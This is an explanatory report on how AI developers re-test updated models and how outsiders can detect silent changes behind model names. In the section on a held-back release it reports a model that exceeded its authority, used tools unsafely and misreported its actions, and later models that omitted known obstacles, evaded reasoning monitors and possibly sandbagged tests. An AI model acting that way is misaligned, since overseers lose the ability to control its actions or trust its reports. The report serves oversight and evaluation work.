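OpenAI published a system card for o1, its first full reasoning model, on 5 December 2024, the day it released the model. The card has results for two versions, labelled a near-final checkpoint and the 5 December release. OpenAI ran several tests of disallowed content on the release version, but it ran its Preparedness Framework tests for severe risks on the near-final checkpoint. The outside testers who tried to make the model misbehave also used that checkpoint.

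OpenAI said in the card that the earlier results still applied because the base model had stayed the same and the later changes were "incremental post-training improvements" that made o1 better at following instructions and required formats. When the Financial Times asked about this kind of testing in April 2025, the company said the checkpoints it tested were "basically identical" to the models it launched.

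Better formatting, a seemingly harmless change, can greatly raise a capability score, as it helped to do when Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 a search tool. A model that follows instructions more reliably may also get further in a long hacking task, even if it has learned nothing new about hacking.

Checking OpenAI's claim would require running the same severe-risk tests on both versions of o1, with the same tools and number of attempts, and publishing the difference with its margin of error. If each version solves about half of 100 independent tasks, the margin on the difference is roughly plus or minus 14 percentage points, so a finding of "no significant difference" would rule out only large differences. With 1,000 tasks, the margin falls to about 4 points. OpenAI could have begun with the agentic tests, where formatting errors are most likely to end an attempt early.

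Some mismatch is hard to avoid because severe-risk tests take weeks and developers often keep improving a model until shortly before launch. OpenAI deserves credit for labelling the checkpoints, because readers could not have noticed the problem if the card had given one set of scores under the name "o1".

### Addenda that compare old and new versions

OpenAI did much better with its GPT-5 update of 3 October 2025. After working with more than 170 mental-health experts, it changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compares the new version with the one from 15 August. The table shows some of the results.

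| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Acceptable answers, emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Acceptable answers, intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Acceptable answers, extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Acceptable answers, jailbreaks asking for violent content | 94.2% | 96.8% |
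| Correct answers to short factual questions | 46% | 44% |
| Hallucination rate on the same factual questions | 49% | 52% |

The addendum is valuable because it covers much more than the purpose of the update. OpenAI repeated its tests for hate, sexual content, weapons-related requests and other harms, and 12 of the 13 categories improved. The addendum also reports slight declines on extremism and factual accuracy.

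The two biggest gains should be read more cautiously. OpenAI created those tests for this update and later ran them on the August version. It built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowers the older version's score. Even an unchanged model would probably do a little better on a second try at questions chosen because it had failed them. That effect is unlikely to account for a rise from 27% to 93%, but it means the scores don't measure how much ChatGPT improved in ordinary conversations, as OpenAI warns.

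The addendum came out 24 days after the update reached users, and it has no tests of severe risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI presumably thought that training about distress would not affect those risks. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the same kind of assumption about o1.

OpenAI was quicker and more thorough the following summer. It published *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 6 August, the day the update began. It had published the card for the original models, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), only four weeks earlier. The July versions stayed in use in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and in ChatGPT Work, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" now referred to different models in different products. The August card labels the versions "July" and "August" throughout to distinguish them.

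For the August versions, OpenAI repeated its assessments of biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, reached the same ratings as in July, and kept the July safeguards. It measured capability at the highest reasoning effort, to estimate the most the models could do. It measured ordinary safety at the lowest, because most people use the models at that setting.

The August card also has scores for the May and June updates of GPT-5.5 Instant, which the new models replaced in ChatGPT. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, designed to draw out bad responses, 96.7% of the June version's responses were acceptable, compared with 90.1% of the new Sol's, so the share of bad responses tripled.

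OpenAI released Sol anyway. A trial with real users had shown no increase in bad responses about self-harm, and OpenAI said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. That trial is better evidence than the one for the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which measured whether people liked the answers. Still, few conversations are about self-harm, and even fewer of those are long and adversarial, so a trial among ordinary users could easily miss the problem. Because OpenAI published the scores, outsiders can at least question the decision.

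Even this card leaves out some results. OpenAI writes that both new models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in a web page or document to take over the model, about as well as earlier ones. But the table of results has no score for Luna or for the June version that people were using at the time.

### What OpenAI re-tested in October 2026

OpenAI updated its general models at least three times in October 2026. On October 7 it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update card for the models it was putting into ordinary ChatGPT conversations. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*, paying customers got Sol and everyone else got Luna, while the models in Work and Codex again stayed the same. OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

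GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that can operate desktop software, followed on 26 October. TrustList's *GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) takes this date from OpenAI's list of API changes. OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day. The table shows what the two documents cover on ordinary safety and on how the models behave when they act for users.

| Area | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 7 October | GPT-6.1 Terra, 26 October |
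|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Difficult prompts, users under 18, images | The same, plus tasks the model carries out with tools |
| Attacks on the model | Jailbreaks, including ones over several turns; prompt injection | Jailbreaks; prompt injection |
| Health | Two health benchmarks and simulated conversations about mental health | The same |
| Factual errors | Cases that users had flagged | The same |
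| Conduct | Obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and automatic reviews, being honest about obstacles | Respecting warnings and automatic reviews, leaving a planted target alone, not deceiving users |
| Carried over | Work and Codex kept their existing models | Safeguards built for GPT-6 Astra |

These are broad sets of tests for updates issued within weeks of the original GPT-6 models. They cover areas where OpenAI had missed or played down problems, such as honesty about obstacles and mental health in long conversations. The planted target is something the model has no permission to attack, like the one in OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Cyber.

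An update needs testing even when it keeps a familiar product name, as OpenAI's Terra models show. In July, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Terra High for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the company rates GPT-6.1 Terra Critical. This rating means that, with suitable tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new attack on such a target. A customer who upgraded would have moved from a High model to a Critical one in under four months, at half the price.

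Some of Astra's safeguards probably transfer well to Terra. A classifier that screens conversations can do much the same job whichever model wrote the text. But a model's own tendency to refuse does not carry over automatically, so OpenAI was right to repeat the jailbreak tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* describes the model as matching Astra on one benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. An attacker who got past the safeguards could therefore afford many more attempts, and a test with a fixed number of attempts would not reflect that.

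The third update, to GPT-6 Luna, came three days after Terra, with another OpenAI addendum dated 29 October. ChatGPT's free users had received an earlier version of Luna on its release in early October. If the update replaced that version, a review held every six months would have come too late for it.

### The update that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI did so because the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had improved in some areas but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within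 its authority and communicating its actions.

Jain also said that OpenAI wanted the model to give up less easily on hard tasks, but that a more persistent model may also be more inclined to work around a restriction. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have given the model credit for its persistence without detecting the harm.

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in April 2025 even though some testers felt that something was off. It later held back a flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of results about the model's behaviour. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had done so because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

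OpenAI has not published a system card or scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, though there was less need for a card because the public never had access to the model. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November alongside GPT-6.2 Sol, with a system card. Passages from the card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, say that both models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for inaccurate reporting. Without that model's scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra fixed the problem or whether OpenAI accepted more inaccurate reporting.

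The GPT-6.2 card otherwise discloses what became worse. OpenAI reports that the models were less resistant to jailbreaks, which led it to adjust their refusals, and that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some monitoring of its reasoning. The card also includes outside evaluations that disagree with OpenAI's own. Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology, while OpenAI's tests showed little change. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, though the testers may have measured different skills.

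System cards can change after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September and has a change log. Six days later, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable. A citation to a card therefore needs the card's date as well as the model's.

### The record by release

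| Release | Document | Version tested | Delay after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, 5 December 2024 | System card | Near-final checkpoint for severe risks; release version for several other tests | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental), 25 March 2025 | Model card | Gemini 2.5 Pro | About three weeks |
| GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | No card; some scores on a web page | GPT-4.1 | About a month |
| GPT-5 default model, updated 3 October 2025 | Addendum | 15 August and 3 October versions | 24 days |
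| GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | No card of its own | GPT-5.2 Instant and Thinking | No card known |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | No card of its own | GPT-5.4 Thinking | No card known |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, updated 6 August 2026 | Update card | August versions | None |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna in ChatGPT, October 2026 | Update card, 7 October | October versions | None apparent |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, 26 October 2026 | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card | GPT-6.1 Terra | None |
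| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | None | Internal tests, unpublished | Not released |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | System card | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | None |

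## Can an outsider tell whether the model in use is the one that was tested?

A system card helps customers only if it describes the model they are using. With ordinary software, users can check whether a security notice applies to them by comparing the affected versions it lists with the version they have. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that users of hosted AI models can't make this check, because the configuration behind a model's name can change over time and even differ between users on the same day. They call a safety claim "unbound" if nobody can work out later which configuration it was about. An unbound claim may be true of the model the developer tested, but customers can't tell whether it applies to the model they are using.

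To connect a published test with a model in use, an outsider needs what Abraham and Bucknall call a chain of custody. The developer has to name the snapshot it tested, and the service has to keep offering that snapshot so that others can repeat the tests. The outsider also needs proof that a request for the snapshot reaches it, and that the system prompt and filters are the same as in the tests.

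OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which are names for families of models. API customers can request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card that links the scores to a particular snapshot.

An auditor who guesses the right snapshot and repeats a test might find that the model refuses 95% of harmful requests, where the card reported 98%. The weights may have changed, the API may have different filters from the tested system, or the auditor may have run the test differently. The API returns a model name with each answer, but OpenAI supplies that name and the auditor can't independently check it. OpenAI's usage policies don't help either, because they apply to the whole service and not to particular snapshots.

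OpenAI also returns a code called system_fingerprint, which is meant to identify the configuration behind an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months and concluded that no endpoint was stable enough to serve as a reference, even when they requested a dated snapshot. Some of the changes in the code may have made no difference to users, since a server software update could be enough to change it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* detected no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints it monitored in 2025. An outsider can't tell from a new code alone whether the change behind it is important.

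### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall checked how much of this chain exists across the industry. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, covers nine companies that offer their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covers seven hosts, which serve models from several developers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

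The scorecard has 29 questions about version names, changelogs, chatbots, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. Four separate questions apply to hosts. One rater answered them all using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the companies independently.

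| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or versioned names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Compares safety between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can fix on | 5 of 9 |
| Describes changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 of 9 |
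| Flags changes relevant to safety in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets outsiders trace an API answer to the matching evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Links its content policy to particular versions | 0 of 9 |

The count for changes in behaviour is uncertain because the paper gives two figures, four of nine companies in the text and three in the item score in brackets that follows.

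Anthropic is the one company that gets partial credit for naming the snapshot it tested. It has used fixed model identifiers since the Claude 4.6 generation, but some scores in its Opus 4.7 system card come from internal snapshots.

The total scores are less useful than the individual answers. The average was 16.4 out of 37, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Cohere scored 22, but two questions about chatbots did not apply to it, so its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's (62.9% against 62.2%). Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two. The hosts' test was fairly lenient, since five of those six scored three without disclosing the numerical precision at which they ran each model.

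Like SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks, these scores measure what companies publish, not how safe their models are. Another weakness is that only one person rated the companies, although Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples wherever every company scored zero. Their central finding, that no company offers the complete chain, therefore seems more reliable than the ranking.

The model in use is hardest to identify in chatbots. None of the seven companies with a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used at a given time, and only Mistral included chatbot updates in its changelog for developers. A regulator who sees a chatbot give dangerous advice can't assume that a business using the same company's API has the same model.

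Different companies also withdraw the same model at different times. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Someone who wanted to repeat an old test might still find the model on Bedrock, but Amazon's filters may not match Anthropic's.

### Detecting a change from outside

Outsiders can look for changes without the provider's help by comparing two batches of answers and testing whether they differ more than chance would explain. One answer from each batch isn't enough, because a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. The software usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities.

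Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that works as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts. In the main experiments, these were 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a reference. For an open-weight model, the reference can be a copy of the published weights. For a closed model, it has to be something like the same API on an earlier date.
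3. Send the same prompts to the service, with the same settings.
4. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and count the positions at which they have the same token.
5. Calculate whether answers from different batches match less often than answers from the same batch.

For example, suppose that, on average, two reference answers match at 20 of 50 positions, two service answers also match at 20, and a reference answer matches a service answer at only 17. The distance between the batches is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6, before rescaling. The tester then pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new batches and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of these splits give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is about 0.003, and the tester can be fairly confident that the service differs from the reference.

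With 250 answers from each source and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change such as quantization, was 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. They flagged 11, counting an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. One of the researchers, Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and say they shared nothing with any of the providers before publication.

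*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports less success with the same test. On smaller models, the test's power to detect 8-bit quantization was below 20% and usually close to the 5% expected by chance. On larger models, its power fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version.

Partial changes are common, because providers introduce updates gradually and faults may affect only some servers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025, which went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

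Simpler checks did no better. When Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves, the answers named the family and developer but rarely gave a correct size or precision. Benchmarks barely separated the versions. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its quantized version scored 77.8%. Exact comparison failed because outputs differed even for the same model. With random sampling switched off, the outputs of commercial services still never exactly matched those of the researchers' own copy.

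*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a more sensitive test for partial changes. With a few hundred queries, the test detected when 10% of requests went to a different model, and it met its false-alarm standard on all 26 ordinary, honest endpoints. But testers have to score the answers on their own machines, which presumably requires a copy of the model and would rule out most closed models.

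### Cheaper ways to watch continuously

The tests above compare whole passages of text, so repeating them every hour is expensive. Two newer methods need only one token per answer.

The first method uses the log probabilities (logarithms of the token probabilities) that some APIs return with their answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes sending each endpoint the letter "x", requesting a single token, and averaging the log probabilities over repeated requests, because they fluctuate slightly even when the model is the same. Fine-tuning or quantizing a model usually changes nearly all its weights a little, so even an unrelated prompt can reveal the change. In controlled tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

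Chauvin and colleagues developed a method that detects changes to a model from the tokens it outputs. The method looks for border inputs, which are prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it switches between two. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives only one of them.

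To find border inputs, the researchers sent each endpoint many very short prompts, three times each, and kept those that produced more than one answer. They sampled each one 50 times as a reference. Later they repeated five of the prompts three times each and compared the results. One prompt would not be enough, because an evenly tied prompt gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. But the chance that all five do so is about 1 in 1,000 (0.25⁵).

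The table compares the methods' results in controlled tests and gives the cost of hourly checks for a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The accuracy score is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Needs log probabilities | Cost per year | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice algebra questions | No | $332 | 0.88 |
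| Test by Gao and colleagues | No | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log probabilities of one token | Yes | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | No | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The border-input figure comes from a later study with a partly different set of models, so the small differences between the top scores mean little. The test by Gao and colleagues scored poorly here partly because many of the changes were extremely small.

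Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first token. They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. All 131 endpoints were cheap, so the method may work less often on the most advanced models.

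When the weights are secret, an outsider using any of these methods can compare a model only with its own earlier answers, as Facchini did with gpt-4.1. This can show that the model has changed since the first sample, but not that the first sample came from the version described in the system card. The developer could help by publishing answers from the tested snapshot along with the card. A provider that wanted to hide a change might still recognise the test prompts and treat them differently.

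### A detected change may not matter

A method that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect many changes that no user would notice. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* cannot distinguish an infrastructure change from a new model. In one example, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converted tokens into text.

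Larger differences are not always important either. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between versions with the gap in their accuracy on programming problems and found only a moderate relationship. Distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gap. Some pairs of versions were far apart but equally inaccurate, because they gave different wrong answers.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test meant to ignore harmless adjustments. It flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature 8% of the time. But it also flagged 61% of changes in reasoning effort, the setting for how long a model works on an answer. A customer would want to know about that change, but it doesn't mean the provider has swapped the model.

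The opposite error, missing a real change, is more worrying for safety. If a provider loosened its filter for questions about weapons, the model would still give the same responses when prompted with the letter "x" or a passage from Wikipedia. To detect the change, a tester would have to send requests close to the filter's limit. These methods are therefore most useful as a cheap way to decide when to run proper safety tests.

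Signs of a model change would be more useful if providers answered questions about them. The researchers who tracked log probabilities asked four providers about suspected changes in 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius AI added that it made changes regularly.

### Version records and secure hardware

The simplest remedy is a public history of each alias, showing when it began to point to each snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall could reconstruct the changes behind deepseek-chat only because DeepSeek had recorded them in its release notes. Such a history takes almost no effort to maintain, but customers have to trust the provider to keep it accurate, and it won't show changes to the filters unless the provider records those too.

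A content hash is a more reliable way to identify a model version. It is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the code. Abraham and Bucknall report that Replicate identifies each deployment by its hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can note the hash and ask for the same version a year later.

A matching hash is evidence that the tested and deployed versions are identical, but an evaluator who can't inspect the files still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names. The hash also covers only what is in the package, so a separate filter on the host's servers could change without affecting it.

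A signed version record can also cover the rest of the system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for a public agency that uses a model to assess grant applications. The agency signs a list of hashes for the approved model, the scoring criteria, the prompt template and the software that runs them. It puts the list in a transparency log, a public record that would expose any later attempt to rewrite it. If an applicant complains, the agency can't secretly substitute a different prompt and claim to have used it all along.

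A signed list shows what the agency approved, but not what its computers ran. Hardware attestation is meant to show what ran. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware hashes whatever is loaded into that environment, then signs the hashes with a key that nobody can extract.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype in which the developer loads its encrypted model into a secure environment and the auditor loads the encrypted tests, so neither reveals its secrets to the other. The hardware runs the tests and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the tests to the result. When a customer later uses the model in another secure environment, the software there checks that the model's hash matches the audited one and stops if it doesn't.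 Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small Llama model at fewer than 2 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs these models. The cost was $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. (The paper's summary puts the difference at 21.7 times, which appears to leave out the extra cost of the secure environment.)

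Most of that slowdown came from running the model without a GPU. Cai and colleagues tested a secure mode on an Nvidia H100 GPU and found that it reduced a similar model's total output by less than 3% when the model handled 64 requests at once, and by about 15% when it handled one at a time. Speed is therefore no longer a strong objection, at least for small models.

The largest models are harder to verify because they need many chips working together. Schnabl and colleagues reported in 2025 that secure environments did not support several GPUs at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that checking that a model's hash is the same at evaluation and deployment would be feasible within one to four years, but left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. Customers also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers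 have found several ways to attack secure environments.

Few customers can use attestation yet. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon both sell secure computing, but neither offers it for running models on Vertex AI or Bedrock.

Even perfect attestation would show only whether two configurations are the same. If the developer fixed a spelling mistake in the system prompt, the hash would no longer match that of the tested configuration. Someone would still have to decide whether the change was important enough to need new tests.

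### Permission to test

Some providers' contracts discourage outsiders from running these tests. Abraham and Bucknall found restrictions in the terms of six of the nine companies. Cohere's are the most explicit, prohibiting use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them, which could plausibly cover some benchmarking. Together AI, a host, also forbids "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

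Abraham and Bucknall count both kinds of clause as restrictions, so not all six are outright bans. A university researcher who measures bias is not obviously competing with OpenAI, and Facchini and others have published tests of these companies' models. The risk is greater for someone who works for a rival or sells evaluations. Abraham and Bucknall cite press reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, with benchmarking among the concerns.

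Their remedy is a safe harbour, a legal rule that would protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. They suggest that testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. They pair the safe harbour with three triggers for disclosing or re-testing changes.

How much a safe harbour helps would depend on its details. A strict ban on commercial purposes could exclude paid auditors, who may be best equipped to do the work. If testers had to notify the provider beforehand, the provider could prepare for the test. Protection from lawsuits would be of little use to a researcher whose account the provider could close, so the safe harbour would also need to protect access.

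Providers have reasons for secrecy. Abraham and Bucknall expect them to resist disclosure rules because of the costs, greater exposure to audits and less freedom to make quick changes. Disclosure can also create security risks. An attacker could use a detailed description of a filter to get round it, and researchers have used log probabilities to recover prompts and details of a model's internal structure. Cai and colleagues note that several providers removed or restricted an API feature after researchers showed that it could expose a model's full output probabilities.

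These are good reasons to keep weights, filter rules and some API data private, but much weaker reasons to leave the tested snapshot's name out of a system card or withhold the date an alias moved to a new snapshot. Publishing these details wouldn't help an attacker much, and it would at least let customers tell when a published test result no longer applied to the model they were using.

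## How can an update be re-tested without repeating every test?

After changing a model, a developer has to decide how much of the old safety evidence still applies. Repeating every test would settle the question, but some take far longer than others. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on testing for severe risks by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that automated tests, such as sets of science questions, are fairly quick to run but often give an incomplete picture. Two slower methods give better evidence. In expert red teaming, specialists try to draw out harmful behaviour, and in uplift studies, researchers measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

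A full evaluation that includes such studies can take weeks. If it takes four weeks and the developer releases an update every week, the tested version will be about four updates old when the results arrive. It is more practical to run quick tests on every update and save full evaluations for the updates that need them.

### What should trigger a full evaluation

Companies' own plans use several kinds of trigger, and researchers have proposed others. Each has a different blind spot.

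| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used for further training | Large amounts of extra training | Small fine-tunes, new prompts, new tools | Almost nothing |
| Elapsed time | Slow accumulation of changes, and better outside methods of using an unchanged model | Anything that goes wrong before the deadline | One evaluation per period |
| Measured capability | Higher scores, whatever caused them | Skills outside the tests, and skills that poor elicitation fails to bring out | A short set of tests per update |
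| Behavioural drift | Changes in refusals, formats and decisions | Old failures that persist, and rare new ones | The same prompts on both versions |
| Changed component | Edits to prompts, filters, tools and routing | Whether the edit had any effect | A log entry |

Abraham and Bucknall propose a system with three triggers, each of which leads to a different duty:

- A capability trigger applies when an update shifts benchmark scores by more than a set amount, significantly changes refusals on a fixed set of safety questions, or adds a dangerous ability that the model lacked before. The provider would have to carry out a full re-evaluation.
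- A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large set of prompts move by more than a set amount, or when it becomes noticeably better or worse at following a required format. The provider would have to update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a system prompt, classifier, search system, router, tool, tokenizer or limit on computation. The provider would have to log and disclose the change within a fixed time.

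It makes sense to match the duty to the change, since a provider that edits a prompt should only have to log the edit, not spend a month testing it. But the capability and drift triggers depend on measurements, so someone has to test every update to find out whether either applies. Only the component trigger can be applied without a test. In practice it would probably come first. A logged change would lead to a short test, which would show whether the update needed a full evaluation.

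Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative but give no numbers, so regulators would still have to set them, which is the hardest part. They also warn that providers may tune their models to the fixed tests while behaviour drifts in areas the tests don't cover. Rotating the tests, or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, would reduce this problem. If outsiders built a better harness for an unchanged model, none of the three triggers would apply, so the system also needs a time limit.

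In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society takes a simpler approach and sorts updates by purpose. Updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to a new platform would need a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools would need a simplified assessment or none. Policymakers would encourage updates that improve safety.

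A developer can apply these tiers before running any test, so classifying an update takes little effort. But the top tier is very broad. If it included the 61.1% of updates that The Future Society classed as potentially raising systemic risk, each of the five developers in its study would have faced about one comprehensive assessment a month.

The more serious problem is that an update's purpose is a poor guide to its effects. OpenAI meant its April 2025 GPT-4o update to improve the model's personality, which sounds minor. A safety update can also do damage, for example by making a medical assistant refuse ordinary questions about overdoses. The tiers would work better as a first guess that could be revised after a short test.

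### Small changes add up

A trigger for re-testing should also compare each update with the last fully tested model, so that small changes add up. Anthropic's old rules did this for compute. Three successive updates that each multiply compute by 1.9, for example, would each stay below a fourfold trigger if compared only with the previous version, but together they multiply compute by about 6.9.

The same thing happens with behaviour. If a developer tolerates a fall of up to 2 percentage points in the refusal rate for harmful requests, three updates that each lower the rate by 1.5 points will all pass when compared only with the previous version, even though the rate will have fallen by 4.5 points in total. Developers should therefore compare each update with the previous version, to help find the update that caused a problem, and with the last fully tested version, to check whether the published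 evidence still applies.

### How many responses a comparison needs

Even a simple comparison can be expensive when the failures are rare. Suppose the old version gives harmful answers to 1% of a certain kind of request, and the developer wants to know whether an update has raised this to 2%. The number of responses needed from each version is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

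Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates, 0.01 and 0.02. The term z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The term z₂ sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real rise of this size, and is 0.84 for 80% power. This gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 responses per version.

Testing for failures that are ten times as rare takes about ten times as many responses. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 responses per version.

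Testing for more kinds of harm requires more responses, both because each category needs its own sample and because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. A developer that tests ten categories at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The simplest correction is to test each category at the 0.5% level, which raises z₁ to 2.81. The developer then needs about 3,900 responses per category, or 39,000 per version. A human grader who spent a minute on each response would need 650 hours to read them all.

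The formula assumes independent responses. Asking the model 23 questions 100 times each also produces 2,300 responses, but it mostly shows how the model handles those 23 questions. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) notes more generally that repeated outputs measure variation within one request and don't create new requests.

Developers can use fewer requests by giving both versions the same ones and counting only those where the results differ. In the best case, the new version fails on every request that the old one failed on, plus another 1% of all requests, and about 800 requests are enough. If the two versions fail on unrelated requests, using the same requests for both doesn't reduce the number needed.

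### Why a change in behaviour is not always a fault

A developer that cannot afford to grade every response can start by finding the requests that the new version handles differently. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a drift statistic for this:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request drawn at random from those the system receives, and g is the type of outcome each version produces, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. D is the probability that the two versions produce different types of outcome.

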